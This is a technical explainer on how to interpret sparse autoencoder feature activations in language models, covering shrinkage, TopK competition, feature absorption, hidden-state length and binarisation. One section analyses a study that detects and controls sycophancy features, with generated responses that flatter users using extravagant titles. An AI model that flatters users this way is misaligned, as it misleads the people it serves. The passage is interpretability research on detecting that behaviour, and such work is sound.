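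In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features separated the categories better than the individual entries of the hidden state did:

| Dataset | Hidden-state entries | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 categories) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions (6 categories) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |

Emotions had the lowest SAE scores of the five datasets. If the categories are equally common, the activation provides a fraction of the information needed to identify the category, and that fraction is the square of the score. A feature at the emotion average of 0.446 would provide about 20%. Even this may overstate how informative SAE features are, because a feature automatically scores 1 if all its activations fall in one category, which is more likely for features that rarely fire.

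The plots are more relevant to activation size than the averages are. Some features were active on several categories, typically at a different level for each. If a feature is usually around 20 on business news and around 40 on sports, a change from 20 to 40 indicates a change of topic. The size is informative, but 40 would not mean twice as much of one concept as 20.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports that the most reliable evidence for a concept in a transformer comes from the highest scores, which agrees with the ratings of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The paper suggests that this pattern may be weaker in SAEs. The sparsity penalty removes weak responses and shrinks the rest, which could reduce the contrast between moderate activations and the strongest ones.

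Strong activations are not a sign of quality when the comparison is between features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, defined a feature's dominance as its share of the total activation at a token:

ρᵢ = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Across hundreds of SAEs, the features with the highest average dominance were systematically less interpretable and more often near-duplicates of another feature. The ten features that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of the total activation at a token, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. So within one well-chosen feature, a large activation is more likely to fit the label than a small one, but a feature whose activations are large compared with those of other features is less likely to have a label that fits.

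Zhang and Wang also argue that tests of a label should require it to distinguish high activations from low ones, not just predict whether the feature fires.

### Does the feature fire whenever the concept is there?

Aizi proposed finding every occurrence of "Golden Gate Bridge" in a large corpus and plotting the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activation on each. Templeton and colleagues had done a small check of this kind, using the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. In every language, the feature had the highest average activation of any feature. But those sentences are very central examples of the concept, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had found sensitivity hard to measure properly.

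In July 2024, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic tried it on a larger scale. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant a given concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 10. They asked it to consider both how often the text mentioned the concept and how central the concept was to the meaning. They used the same four concepts as in the earlier ratings, but the Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to give enough data. For the other three, they counted the feature as having detected the concept if it was active on any token of the snippet.

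The features mostly did not activate, even on snippets with very high ratings. The brain sciences feature did not activate anywhere in a passage on how axons regrow in the central nervous system, which Claude rated 10. The transit infrastructure feature did not activate on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, nor did the tourist attractions feature on a description of Angkor Wat, both rated 9.

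The ratings seem sound. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed with one another, and the researchers' spot checks agreed with Claude, although the smaller Claude 3 Haiku tended to give all-or-nothing answers. The high correlations in the write-up are between these raters, so they don't test whether the feature's activations rise with the ratings.

The team then looked for more sensitive features by counting how many of the snippets rated 9 or 10 activated each feature in the dictionary. The original three features ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%, well short of the most sensitive. The feature that fired most often on brain science was about experimental methods in studies of people, and the one that fired most often on transit infrastructure was hard to interpret. They found a satisfying feature only for tourist attractions. It was about the history of tourist attractions and fired on every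 snippet rated 9 or above, but it missed some snippets when they lowered the cut-off.

A related feature was often active where the original was not. One fired very close to the word "brain" in contexts that the brain sciences feature missed. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing with Arabic script. Their main feature missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", in five random examples, and a second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one, can cause such gaps. The Anthropic team concluded that one feature's sensitivity does not show how well the whole SAE captures a concept, and that they could not account for every clear instance even with several features together.

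If a feature is silent on most of the texts that are entirely about its concept, a zero doesn't mean the concept is at its weakest. Most of the values averaged over highly relevant texts would be zeros, so the average would depend more on how often the feature fires than on how strongly. Relevance also differs from intensity, since a calm textbook chapter on the psychology of anger would deserve a 10 for relevance to anger.

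Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, got much more favourable results with a method that doesn't use labels. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and checked how many of the new texts activated the feature. They tested features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

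Human readers, who didn't know which texts were which, called 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, and 83% of those that had activated it. So the failures were not due to poor imitations, and some features fail to activate on texts that a person can't tell apart from those that activate them. Average sensitivity was also lower in SAEs with more features.

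These numbers probably differ so much from Anthropic's because Tian and colleagues tested each feature on close imitations of its own examples, while the Anthropic team tested features on everything that fits a short label. A feature labelled "brain sciences" may respond reliably to some narrower kind of neuroscience text that nobody has described precisely. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude many features, including 79% of those in their million-feature SAEs, because the features were too rare or didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. A researcher who searches a feature dictionary for "anger" and takes the best match is also relying on a short label, and should expect sensitivity closer to what the Anthropic team found.

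### Grading the texts

Testing whether activations track a concept's strength requires texts that express the same concept more or less strongly. Emotion datasets often label only the type of emotion, not its strength. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs* (2026), for example, averages each feature's activation over all the texts with a given emotion label and keeps the features in the top 10% for that emotion. The experiment doesn't compare mild anger with extreme anger. The average activation strengths for anger and disgust were positively correlated, as were those for joy and surprise, so a feature chosen this way for anger might also often activate strongly on disgusted texts.

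The typicality ratings that Bolik and colleagues used are graded, but they compared them only with which features fire, not with how strongly.

Averages over texts blur the same distinction. The average activation of a feature over a group of texts is

average = (share of texts on which it fires) × (average activation when it fires)

Suppose a feature fires on 5 of 25 mildly angry texts and 15 of 25 furious ones, always with an activation of 4. Its average activation rises from 0.8 to 2.4 only because it fires on more texts. An average that rises with intensity can therefore come from a feature that only detects whether the concept is present, and detects it more often in more extreme texts.

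In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) used responses graded by sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The prompts described a fictional person and asked a multiple-choice question. The team started with a neutral answer, level 0, and had a model make it more sycophantic three times in a row to get levels +1, +2 and +3. Three rewrites in the opposite direction gave levels −1, −2 and −3, which are increasingly dismissive of the user.

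They ran the responses through Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE with 65,536 features, and averaged each feature's activation over all the responses at each level. They kept a feature as a sycophancy feature if its averages never fell from level 0 to +3, that is, if

ā₀ ≤ ā₊₁ ≤ ā₊₂ ≤ ā₊₃

and as a counter-sycophancy feature if its averages never fell from level 0 to −3. They argue that this keeps features that track the intensity of the behaviour and removes those that merely happen to occur with it.

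As a check on the grading, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash score each response for sycophancy from −10 to 10, and they also rated more specific traits from 0 to 4. These are the averages for 25 prompts at seven levels:

| Level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score | −9.2 | −8.5 | −5.8 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Overt flattery | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
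| Submissive language | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Length in tokens | 351 | 396 | 412 | 454 | 431 | 394 | 370 |

The scores correlate well with the levels overall (0.887 by rank), but most of the change happens between −1 and +1. The "neutral" responses are already quite sycophantic. From +1 the score is close to its ceiling, and +3 scores slightly lower than +2. Flattery is at its maximum for all three positive levels. So the rule requires a feature to rise or stay level over a range where judged sycophancy did not increase.

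The language does become more extravagant over that range, though, and by level +3 the responses had turned into long strings of titles and superlatives, with greetings such as "Dearest All-Powerful Visionary & Omnipotent Architect". The features the rule picked out fit this language. One was originally labeled "God's omnipresence and timeless nature". Another, with a label about throat care with liquids or lozenges, fired on praise for words that flow like nectar. The team gave both new labels that mention sycophancy, but the features' average activations could have risen simply because more of the extreme responses used religious or culinary vocabulary.

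### How many features would pass by chance?

If a feature has nothing to do with sycophancy, its four averages are in random order. Four different numbers can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and only one of these rises at every step, so the feature has a 1/24 chance, or about 4%, of passing the test. In an SAE with 16,384 features, a common size, about 680 unrelated features would pass. In the SAE with 65,536 features that Bohacek and colleagues used, about 2,730 would pass in each direction, or about 5,200 in total after allowing for features that pass in both.

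This assumes that every feature fires often enough to have four different averages. A feature that never fires on these responses has an average of zero at every level, and because the rule accepts ties, it passes as both rising and falling. These features add nothing to a sum of activations, but they inflate the number of features that appear to track sycophancy.

An irrelevant feature can pass because of the rewriting itself, as well as by chance. Each level is one more rewrite away from the original answer, so anything that changes steadily with rewriting, such as length, will look graded. Bohacek and colleagues point out that length doesn't rise steadily over the seven levels, and offer this as evidence that the levels differ in more than style. But the rule applies to each half of the scale separately, and within each half the length falls at every step. If activations are averaged over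 tokens, a feature that fires only on a response's opening words would have a higher average in shorter responses and would pass in both directions. The run-on lists could have a similar effect, because they appear at both −3 and +3.

The team also reports that, in all eleven layers they examined, 30% to 36% of the raw hidden-state entries had averages that rose or fell steadily across the levels. If that means all seven levels, the share is far above chance, since only 2 of the 5,040 possible orders are steady. The rewriting would then have shifted a large part of the hidden state in a consistent direction, and a steady trend would be too common to single out features for sycophancy. If it means only the three levels on which they trained their classifiers (−3, 0 and +3), 2 of the 6 possible orders are steady, so chance alone would produce about 33%.

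Bohacek and colleagues ran several checks on new material, with prompts about culture, politics outside the US, and office situations. In one, they combined the activations of all the selected features and correlated the result with the trait ratings. They compared this with 1,000 random sets of other features of the same size:

| Trait, on new prompts | Selected features | Random features (average) |
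|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Over-eagerness | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Submissive language | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Politeness | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Agreeing with the user's beliefs | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The first four differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. This is good evidence that the selected set as a whole contains real information about flattery and enthusiasm, so it can't consist only of chance passes. It does not show that the set tracks agreement with the user, which is closer to what most researchers mean by sycophancy. (The rewriting didn't steadily increase agreement in the first place. It peaked at level +1.)

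In another check, classifiers using the selected features told levels −3, 0 and +3 apart with 98% to 100% accuracy on the new prompts. These levels are so different that simple classifiers on the raw hidden states also reached 95% to 97% on the original kind of prompt. Setting selected features to zero while the model was writing lowered an independent sycophancy score to 0.33 on 50 prompts, compared with 0.45 to 0.47 when the zeroed features were chosen by simply contrasting sycophantic and neutral responses. The scores varied a lot from prompt to prompt, with a spread of about 0.27 around each average.

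These checks all test the selected features as a group. A group can predict flattery well even if many of its members were selected by chance, because the features that do track flattery carry the signal while the rest add noise. To test whether a particular feature is graded, one could select features on one set of prompts and see which keep their order on a second set. Of the 2,730 features expected to pass by chance in one direction, about 114 would pass again on the second set, and about 5 would also pass on a third.

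Repeating the test would not remove features that follow length or the number of rewrites, because those change in the same way for every prompt. Removing them would take texts whose intensity varies for other reasons, such as reviews by different people that human raters have scored for anger. If the report then gave both the share of texts on which the feature fires and its average activation on those texts, readers could see whether stronger anger increases the activation or only makes the feature fire more often.

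## What besides the concept changes the size of an activation?

Two tokens can express the same amount of anger and still get different activations from the same anger feature. The training penalty may have reduced the activations, stronger features may have displaced this one, a more specific feature may have activated instead, or one token's hidden state may have a larger norm. Some of these distortions affect all tokens similarly and preserve their order, but those that affect only particular tokens can reverse it.

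### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty charges for every unit of activation, so an SAE can lower its loss by making activations slightly too small. Suppose a hidden state contains a units of one feature, whose decoder vector has length one, and nothing else. Giving the feature an activation of f costs

(a − f)² + λf

The cost is lowest where its slope, −2(a − f) + λ, is zero, which gives f = a − λ/2. If that is negative, the best allowed value is zero, so

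f = max(0, a − λ/2)

With λ = 1, a true value of 4 on one token becomes 3.5, a true value of 1 on another becomes 0.5, and any true value up to 0.5 becomes 0. The difference between the two tokens is still 3, but the ratio rises from 4 to 7.

Activations don't always shrink by λ/2, because features overlap. The decoder vectors for anger and customer complaints in the first section, (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), have a cosine of 0.6. If both features are active, the optimal activation of each is 0.5/1.6, or about 0.31, below its true value. Shrinking both at once increases the reconstruction error more when the vectors point partly the same way, so the optimal activations shrink less. The same anger would therefore get a slightly higher activation in a complaint than on its own.

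*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) measured shrinkage by comparing the size of reconstructions with the size they should have. A score of 1 means no bias. Standard ReLU SAEs scored below 1, and the score fell further as the sparsity penalty increased. The measure describes whole reconstructions, so it doesn't show how much any single feature's activation shrinks.

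Their Gated SAE scored about 1. Its encoder computes two numbers for each feature, one that determines whether the feature is active and one that sets the size of its activation, and the penalty applies only to the first. The two calculations share a direction and differ only in scale and offset, so the encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, in which values above the threshold keep their full size.

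TopK SAEs need no penalty on activation size. To check that this prevents shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active features fixed and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were higher on average than the original activations in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, where the changes were also smaller. But the search noticeably improved the reconstruction in both, so individual TopK activations can still be too high or too low even though they are about right on average.

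To correct shrinkage after training, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard SAE and learned one rescaling factor and one shift for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement in reconstruction. They concluded that most of the improvement came from better encoder and decoder directions. So a corrected activation may have the right size on average but still measure a slightly wrong direction.

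### Competition between features

TopK avoids shrinkage but makes each activation depend on the other features at the token. Suppose K is 2 and the encoder computes these values, called pre-activations, before TopK selects the largest:

| Token | Anger | Other features | Anger activation with TopK | Anger activation with a fixed threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
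| B | 3 | 5 and 4 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

TopK keeps only the K largest pre-activations at each token. Tokens A and B have the same pre-activation for anger, but two other features are larger at B, so TopK sets anger to zero there. Token C's pre-activation for anger is only a third as large, but TopK keeps it because little else is active at that token, so anger's activation is higher at C than at B. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using exactly K features on every token is probably not ideal.

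*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using features for the first letter of a word. It looked at tokens where a narrower feature fired and the general feature for the letter did not. With K = 20, the general feature's pre-activation was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. On most of these tokens, then, the encoder had detected the letter and TopK had set the result to zero. With K at 80 or more, the general feature's median rank on such tokens was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger K would not have kept it active.

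*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes the limit. During training, the method keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, K per token on average, so a token with a lot of content can have more active features than a simple one. If the same rule were used after training, a review's activations would depend on which other reviews were in the batch. The method therefore switches to a single threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest surviving activation over many batches. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, activations then no longer depend on the rest of the batch. The last column of the table shows that they also no longer depend on competition within the token.

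A researcher who has a TopK SAE can make the same switch. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold reconstructs hidden states as well as TopK does if it leaves fewer features active on average than the K used in training, but that a lower threshold reconstructs them less well.

Some newer designs bring back competition between features in another form. To avoid choosing K by hand, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, replace TopK with a function called sparsemax. It calculates a threshold for each input, subtracts it from every score and sets negative results to zero, so that the remaining activations add up to 1. A feature's activation can therefore grow because another feature's score is lower. For example, scores of 2, 1.6 and 0.3 give a threshold of 1.3 and activations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the second score is 0.8 instead,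 the threshold is 1 and the first feature's activation rises to 1, although its own score hasn't changed.

### Absorption and splitting

A general feature can also fail to fire because a more specific one has taken over its role during training. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In one of their examples, a Gemma-2-2B feature fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The model can still spell "short", and a linear classifier trained on the same hidden states recognises its first letter. The "short" feature's decoder vector is about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the hidden state. When the team removed the "starts with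 S" component from the "short" feature, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

This happens because training favors using few features. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", and let the hidden state at "short" contain s + t. Two separate features reconstruct this with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature with the decoder vector (s + t)/√2 gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so it reduces both the number of active features and the L1 penalty. Because "short" always starts with S, the merged feature never adds the S direction where it doesn't belong.

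Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only alongside another, the more general feature stopped firing wherever the specific one was active.

The same could happen to an anger feature if the dictionary also contained a feature for, say, furious demands for a refund. The anger feature would be zero on some of the angriest reviews, and its average activation could fall as anger increased.

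Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at a time. Their measure counts a token only if the general feature doesn't fire at all and one other feature clearly takes over, so, as they point out, it misses cases where the general feature fires weakly. Such partial absorption would be especially misleading to anyone interpreting the size of an activation, because the feature would appear to work normally but its activation would be too low.

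Zhang and colleagues measured how the absorption rate depends on sparsity. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features, 22% to 32% of the tokens they tested showed absorption when 20 to 40 features were active per token. With 160 or more active, the rate was at most 2.4% in all their TopK SAEs, but the features became less specific. In the 65,000-feature SAE with K = 640, a letter's main feature fired on at least half of the tokens for an average of about nine different letters. The rate never exceeded 7.8% in ReLU SAEs, but in the sparsest ones the general features fired on only 9% to 70% of the letter's tokens, and no other feature replaced them on the rest.

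They also question whether a general feature that stays at zero has failed to detect its concept. Their feature for words starting with B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", so it may represent something closer to "B near the start". If so, some apparent absorption is an overlap between features whose labels are not quite accurate. Either way, a zero on a word that starts with B would mislead someone relying on the label.

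In feature splitting, several narrower features completely replace a general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l". A researcher who finds all the narrower features can add their activations. This is much harder with absorption, because the absorbing features are numerous and mostly about something else. In Zhang and colleagues' SAEs, each absorbing feature typically accounted for about 1% of the general feature's misses.

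Several groups are trying to prevent both problems during training. Matryoshka SAEs use nested dictionaries in which the smaller ones must reconstruct the hidden state on their own, which encourages general features to keep firing. *C2R* (2026) adds a penalty on pairs of features, computed over a whole batch. Because rare features contribute little to a batch, *C2R* also tests whether the penalty works for them. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, absorption rates for the rare letters Q, J and X were below 10%, no worse than for common letters such as C and S.

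The opposite failure is also possible, in which the specific features disappear and only the general one remains. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, count this as absorption too and calculate when it reduces the training loss. Suppose k specific concepts, such as apple and banana, are active together, and each differs from the general concept "fruit" by a component of length α. In their model, where the penalty λ applies to each active feature, a single fruit feature is cheaper once

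λ > α²k/(k − 1)

This formula comes from comparing two losses. Coding k concepts separately gives a loss of kλ. Using only the shared feature gives λ + kα², because each concept adds an error of α². With two concepts and α = 0.5, the SAE switches to the shared feature at λ = 0.5. Above that point, it has a fruit activation but no separate activation for apples. In tests on synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings.

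### Length, layer and position

The encoder takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, so its output grows with the length of the hidden state as well as with how closely the hidden state matches the feature's direction. A negative bias then makes the relative difference between long and short hidden states larger. The anger feature in the first section has a bias of −0.7. If a hidden state gives a weighted sum of 1, the activation is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A hidden state twice as long in the same direction gives 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, more than four times as much.

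The language model itself makes little use of this length, because most current models rescale the hidden state to a standard length each time a component reads it. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the lengths of hidden states between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths.

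Naihin and Stambler then trained a standard SAE with 65,536 features on Qwen3-8B and divided tokens into four groups by the length of their hidden states. In the longest quarter, the reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the original hidden states, so the activations were far too large overall. Many features also seemed to respond mainly to length. Naihin and Stambler compared the standard SAE with one whose encoder depended less on length. The standard features that had no counterpart in the other SAE fired 22 times as much on the longest quarter of hidden states as on the shortest.

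The alternative encoder scores a feature by

‖x‖ᵃ × cos(x, w)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the hidden state, measured from the decoder bias, and w is the feature's encoder direction. An exponent of 1 gives the usual calculation and 0 ignores length. Training settled on an exponent of about 0.26, so doubling the length raises the score by only about 20%. When each feature had its own exponent, none went above 0.5. The new encoder reconstructed hidden states equally well overall, and the accuracy of the best single feature on eight classification tasks rose from 67% to 81%.

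The standard SAE did better on only one task, sentiment, by 3.5 percentage points. Naihin and Stambler think length carries relevant information for this task. Sentiment is the task most like measuring anger, so assuming that length is only noise would be risky in a study of emotion.

Rescaling each hidden state to length one, as Gao and colleagues did, removes the effect of length but makes each activation depend on what else the hidden state contains. For example, a hidden state that consists only of 3 units of anger contains 1 unit after rescaling. A hidden state with the same 3 units of anger and 4 units of restaurants at right angles to it has length 5, so rescaling leaves 0.6 units of anger.

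The length of the hidden state also varies between layers, since each layer adds to it. Each SAE is normally trained on one layer, with its own dictionary and input scaling, so an activation of 5 on an "anger" feature at layer 5 is not comparable with a 5 at layer 20. The scaling can be hard to see in a finished SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes building the mean and standard deviation of the hidden states into the SAE's weights after training, so that users can feed in hidden states without normalising them.

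The most extreme values occur at particular positions, especially the first token. Models often produce a few enormous entries in the hidden state there, largely regardless of the text. Researchers call these entries massive activations, though they are not SAE feature activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in ten language models, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. Leaving out the first token cut this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so dropping the first token is not a general solution.

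TopK SAEs handle this direction in an arbitrary way. Suppose it is (1, 0) and the hidden state contains 120 units of it. One feature with the decoder vector (1, 0) and an activation of 120 would reconstruct it exactly. So would two features with decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and activations of 100 each:

100 × (0.6, 0.8) + 100 × (0.6, −0.8) = (120, 0)

An L1 penalty favours the single feature because 120 is less than 200. TopK favours neither solution as long as both fit within K. Delisle and Tan found that each SAE had 38 to 106 features that together reconstructed the dominant direction, and almost none of them reappeared when the SAE was retrained from a different random seed. Such features can have very large activations that don't correspond to anything in the text.

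Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in another training run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. So the L1 penalty, which shrinks activations, also helps determine which of many equivalent sets of activations the SAE uses.

The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most information about the text would be. So a near-perfect score doesn't guarantee that activations for ordinary concepts are accurate.

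### Features that are active much of the time

Some features fire on a large share of tokens, even though sparse autoencoders are designed to produce sparse features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether training creates these features by accident, they removed the directions of the dense features from the hidden states and trained a new SAE. The new SAE had hardly any dense features. This didn't happen when they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, so the dense ones seem to reflect something in the language model.

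Sun and colleagues found several features that follow a token's position, measured from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. They measured how far the hidden state extends along each decoder vector, not the activation after JumpReLU has removed low values, so the activations may follow position less closely. Still, a larger activation on such a feature may mean only that the token comes later in its sentence.

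Other dense features seem to change meaning from text to text. A pair of features in Gemma 2 2B distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with pairs like this and asked another language model which of the two meanings the output matched. This judge was undecided in about 2% to 5% of cases when the examples it was given came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If a feature has no fixed meaning, comparing its activations across texts makes little sense, even if they are reliable within one text.

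Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors. An activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to cover both directions along a line. When one is zero, the other is often positive. The difference between their activations shows where the hidden state lies on the line better than either activation alone.

### Comparing one feature with another

Suppose an anger feature and a joy feature both have an activation of 5 at some token. If their decoder vectors have length one, each feature adds a vector of length 5 to the reconstruction, but the two activations are not otherwise comparable. The joy feature may usually reach 40, while the anger feature rarely exceeds 6. A feature's decoder vector may also contain other concepts. For example, the "short" feature needed an activation about five times as large as the general S feature's to contribute the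 same amount of "starts with S".

Researchers can try to put features on a common scale by dividing each activation by the feature's maximum, by replacing it with its quantile (the share of tokens with a lower activation), or by converting it to a z-score, which is the distance from the feature's mean in standard deviations. The effects below follow from the arithmetic:

| Problem | Dividing by the maximum | Quantiles | Z-scores |
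|---|---|---|---|
| Features have different units | solved | solved | solved |
| One token has an extreme value | affects every result | little effect | affects every result |
| Shrinkage subtracts a constant | ratios stay wrong | order is unaffected, except for values cut to zero | remains, because zeros do not shift |
| Features fire at different rates | no correction | distorts the comparison if zeros count | distorts the comparison |
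| Competition or absorption caused a zero | remains | remains | remains |

Dividing each activation by the corpus maximum keeps zeros at zero and preserves ratios, but it makes every scaled value depend on one token. If the highest anger activation in a corpus is 10, an activation of 5 becomes 0.5, but adding one unusual token with an activation of 25 would turn the same 5 into 0.2. A value of 1 means only that the corpus contains nothing higher, so the angriest sentence in a set of polite letters would get the same score as the angriest in a set of threats.

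Extreme values barely affect quantiles, but quantiles discard the distances between activations, and the many zeros make them depend on how often a feature fires. If the anger feature fires on 1% of tokens, even its weakest activation is above the 99th percentile, while a dense feature that fires on 40% of tokens reaches that percentile only with its strongest activations. Ranking each feature's activations only against its other positive values avoids this, but it treats the median positive activation of every feature as equivalent, even though weak activations fit the label much better for some features than for others.

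Z-scores are the most misleading of the three for sparse features. Consider a feature that has an activation of 5 on a share p of tokens and zero on the rest. Its mean is 5p and its standard deviation is 5√(p(1 − p)), so the z-score of an active token is

(5 − 5p) / (5√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p)

Suppose a feature's activation is 5 whenever it fires and 0 otherwise. The z-score of that 5 is 9.9 if the feature fires on 1% of tokens, and 1.2 if it fires on 40%. Both z-scores would be the same if the activation were 500, so for such a feature the z-score measures only how rarely it fires.

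None of the three methods changes the order of tokens within a single feature, apart from possible ties. If competition has put a mildly angry token above a furious one, or a long hidden state has inflated an activation, rescaling doesn't correct the error. We also can't tell from rescaled scores whether equal scores for anger and joy represent equally strong emotions. That would require texts in which people have rated both emotions on a common scale.

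## Is anything lost by recording only whether a feature fired?

Because so many things influence the size of an activation, a researcher might prefer to ignore it and record only whether the feature fired. Binarisation does this by replacing each activation with 1 if it exceeds a threshold, often zero, and with 0 otherwise. If the size carries usable information about a concept, discarding it should make some results worse, and several experiments have measured this effect.

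How much is lost depends on whether the SAE was trained with binary activations. The two restaurant reviews from earlier had 2 and 5 units of anger. An ordinary SAE might give them anger activations of 2 and 5, and binarising these afterwards turns both into 1, which erases the difference. An SAE that can only output 0 or 1 during training can learn to record intensity through which features fire. A single anger feature with a decoder vector of length 3.5 would miss both reviews by 1.5 units, but two features in the anger direction, with lengths 2 and 3, can reconstruct both exactly if the shorter one fires on both reviews and the longer one fires only on the angrier review.

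### SAEs that output only zeros and ones

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained SAEs of this kind. They added one step to a TopK SAE:

x̂ = W_dec Binarise(TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)) + b_dec

Binarise replaces every positive number with 1 and everything else with 0. This makes training awkward, because a small change to the encoder usually leaves the zeros and ones unchanged, so the loss doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. The encoder was trained with the usual workaround, which is to compute the output with the hard step but calculate the adjustments as if the step were a smooth S-shaped curve.

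Most of their results are for skip-transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A skip-transcoder predicts the output of one of the language model's processing blocks from the block's input, and it has an extra linear path from input to output. That path still carries continuous values when the features are limited to zeros and ones, so a purely binary SAE might lose more.

Quirke and colleagues found that binarising feature activations made reconstruction worse. The binary autoencoders explained less of the variance than the continuous ones, and replacing the language model's activations with their output worsened the model's next-token predictions more.

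Labels, on the other hand, seemed to fit better. Llama 3.1 labelled a sample of features by the method of Paulo and colleagues. It then used each label to recognise texts that activate the feature (detection), or to judge whether a highlighted token was one on which the feature fires (fuzzing). The score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

which is 1 for a perfect label. In the smaller of two language models, SmolLM2-135M, the binary features matched or beat the continuous ones on fuzzing at every layer and every value of K.

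That comparison counts all features equally, however often they fire. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each score by the feature's firing rate, the binary versions lost their advantage and the continuous versions scored slightly higher. The binary versions had more features that fire extremely often, and these tended to have poor labels. At one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%.

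A few such features can matter a great deal. Suppose a dictionary has 99 features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one that fires on 50% of tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.896, but the weighted average is

(99 × 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (99 × 0.001 + 0.5) = 0.57

The plain average is what you would expect for a feature picked at random from the dictionary, and the weighted average is what you would expect for an activation picked at random from a text. The weighted average is the right one for someone who reads off everything active in a document, because they will keep running into the feature that fires half the time. It matters less to someone who has chosen and checked a single anger feature.

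Quirke and colleagues also trained one binary and one continuous version on the larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, and there the binary one won even after weighting:

| Test | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, all features equal | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by firing rate | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, all features equal | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by firing rate | 0.702 | 0.670 |

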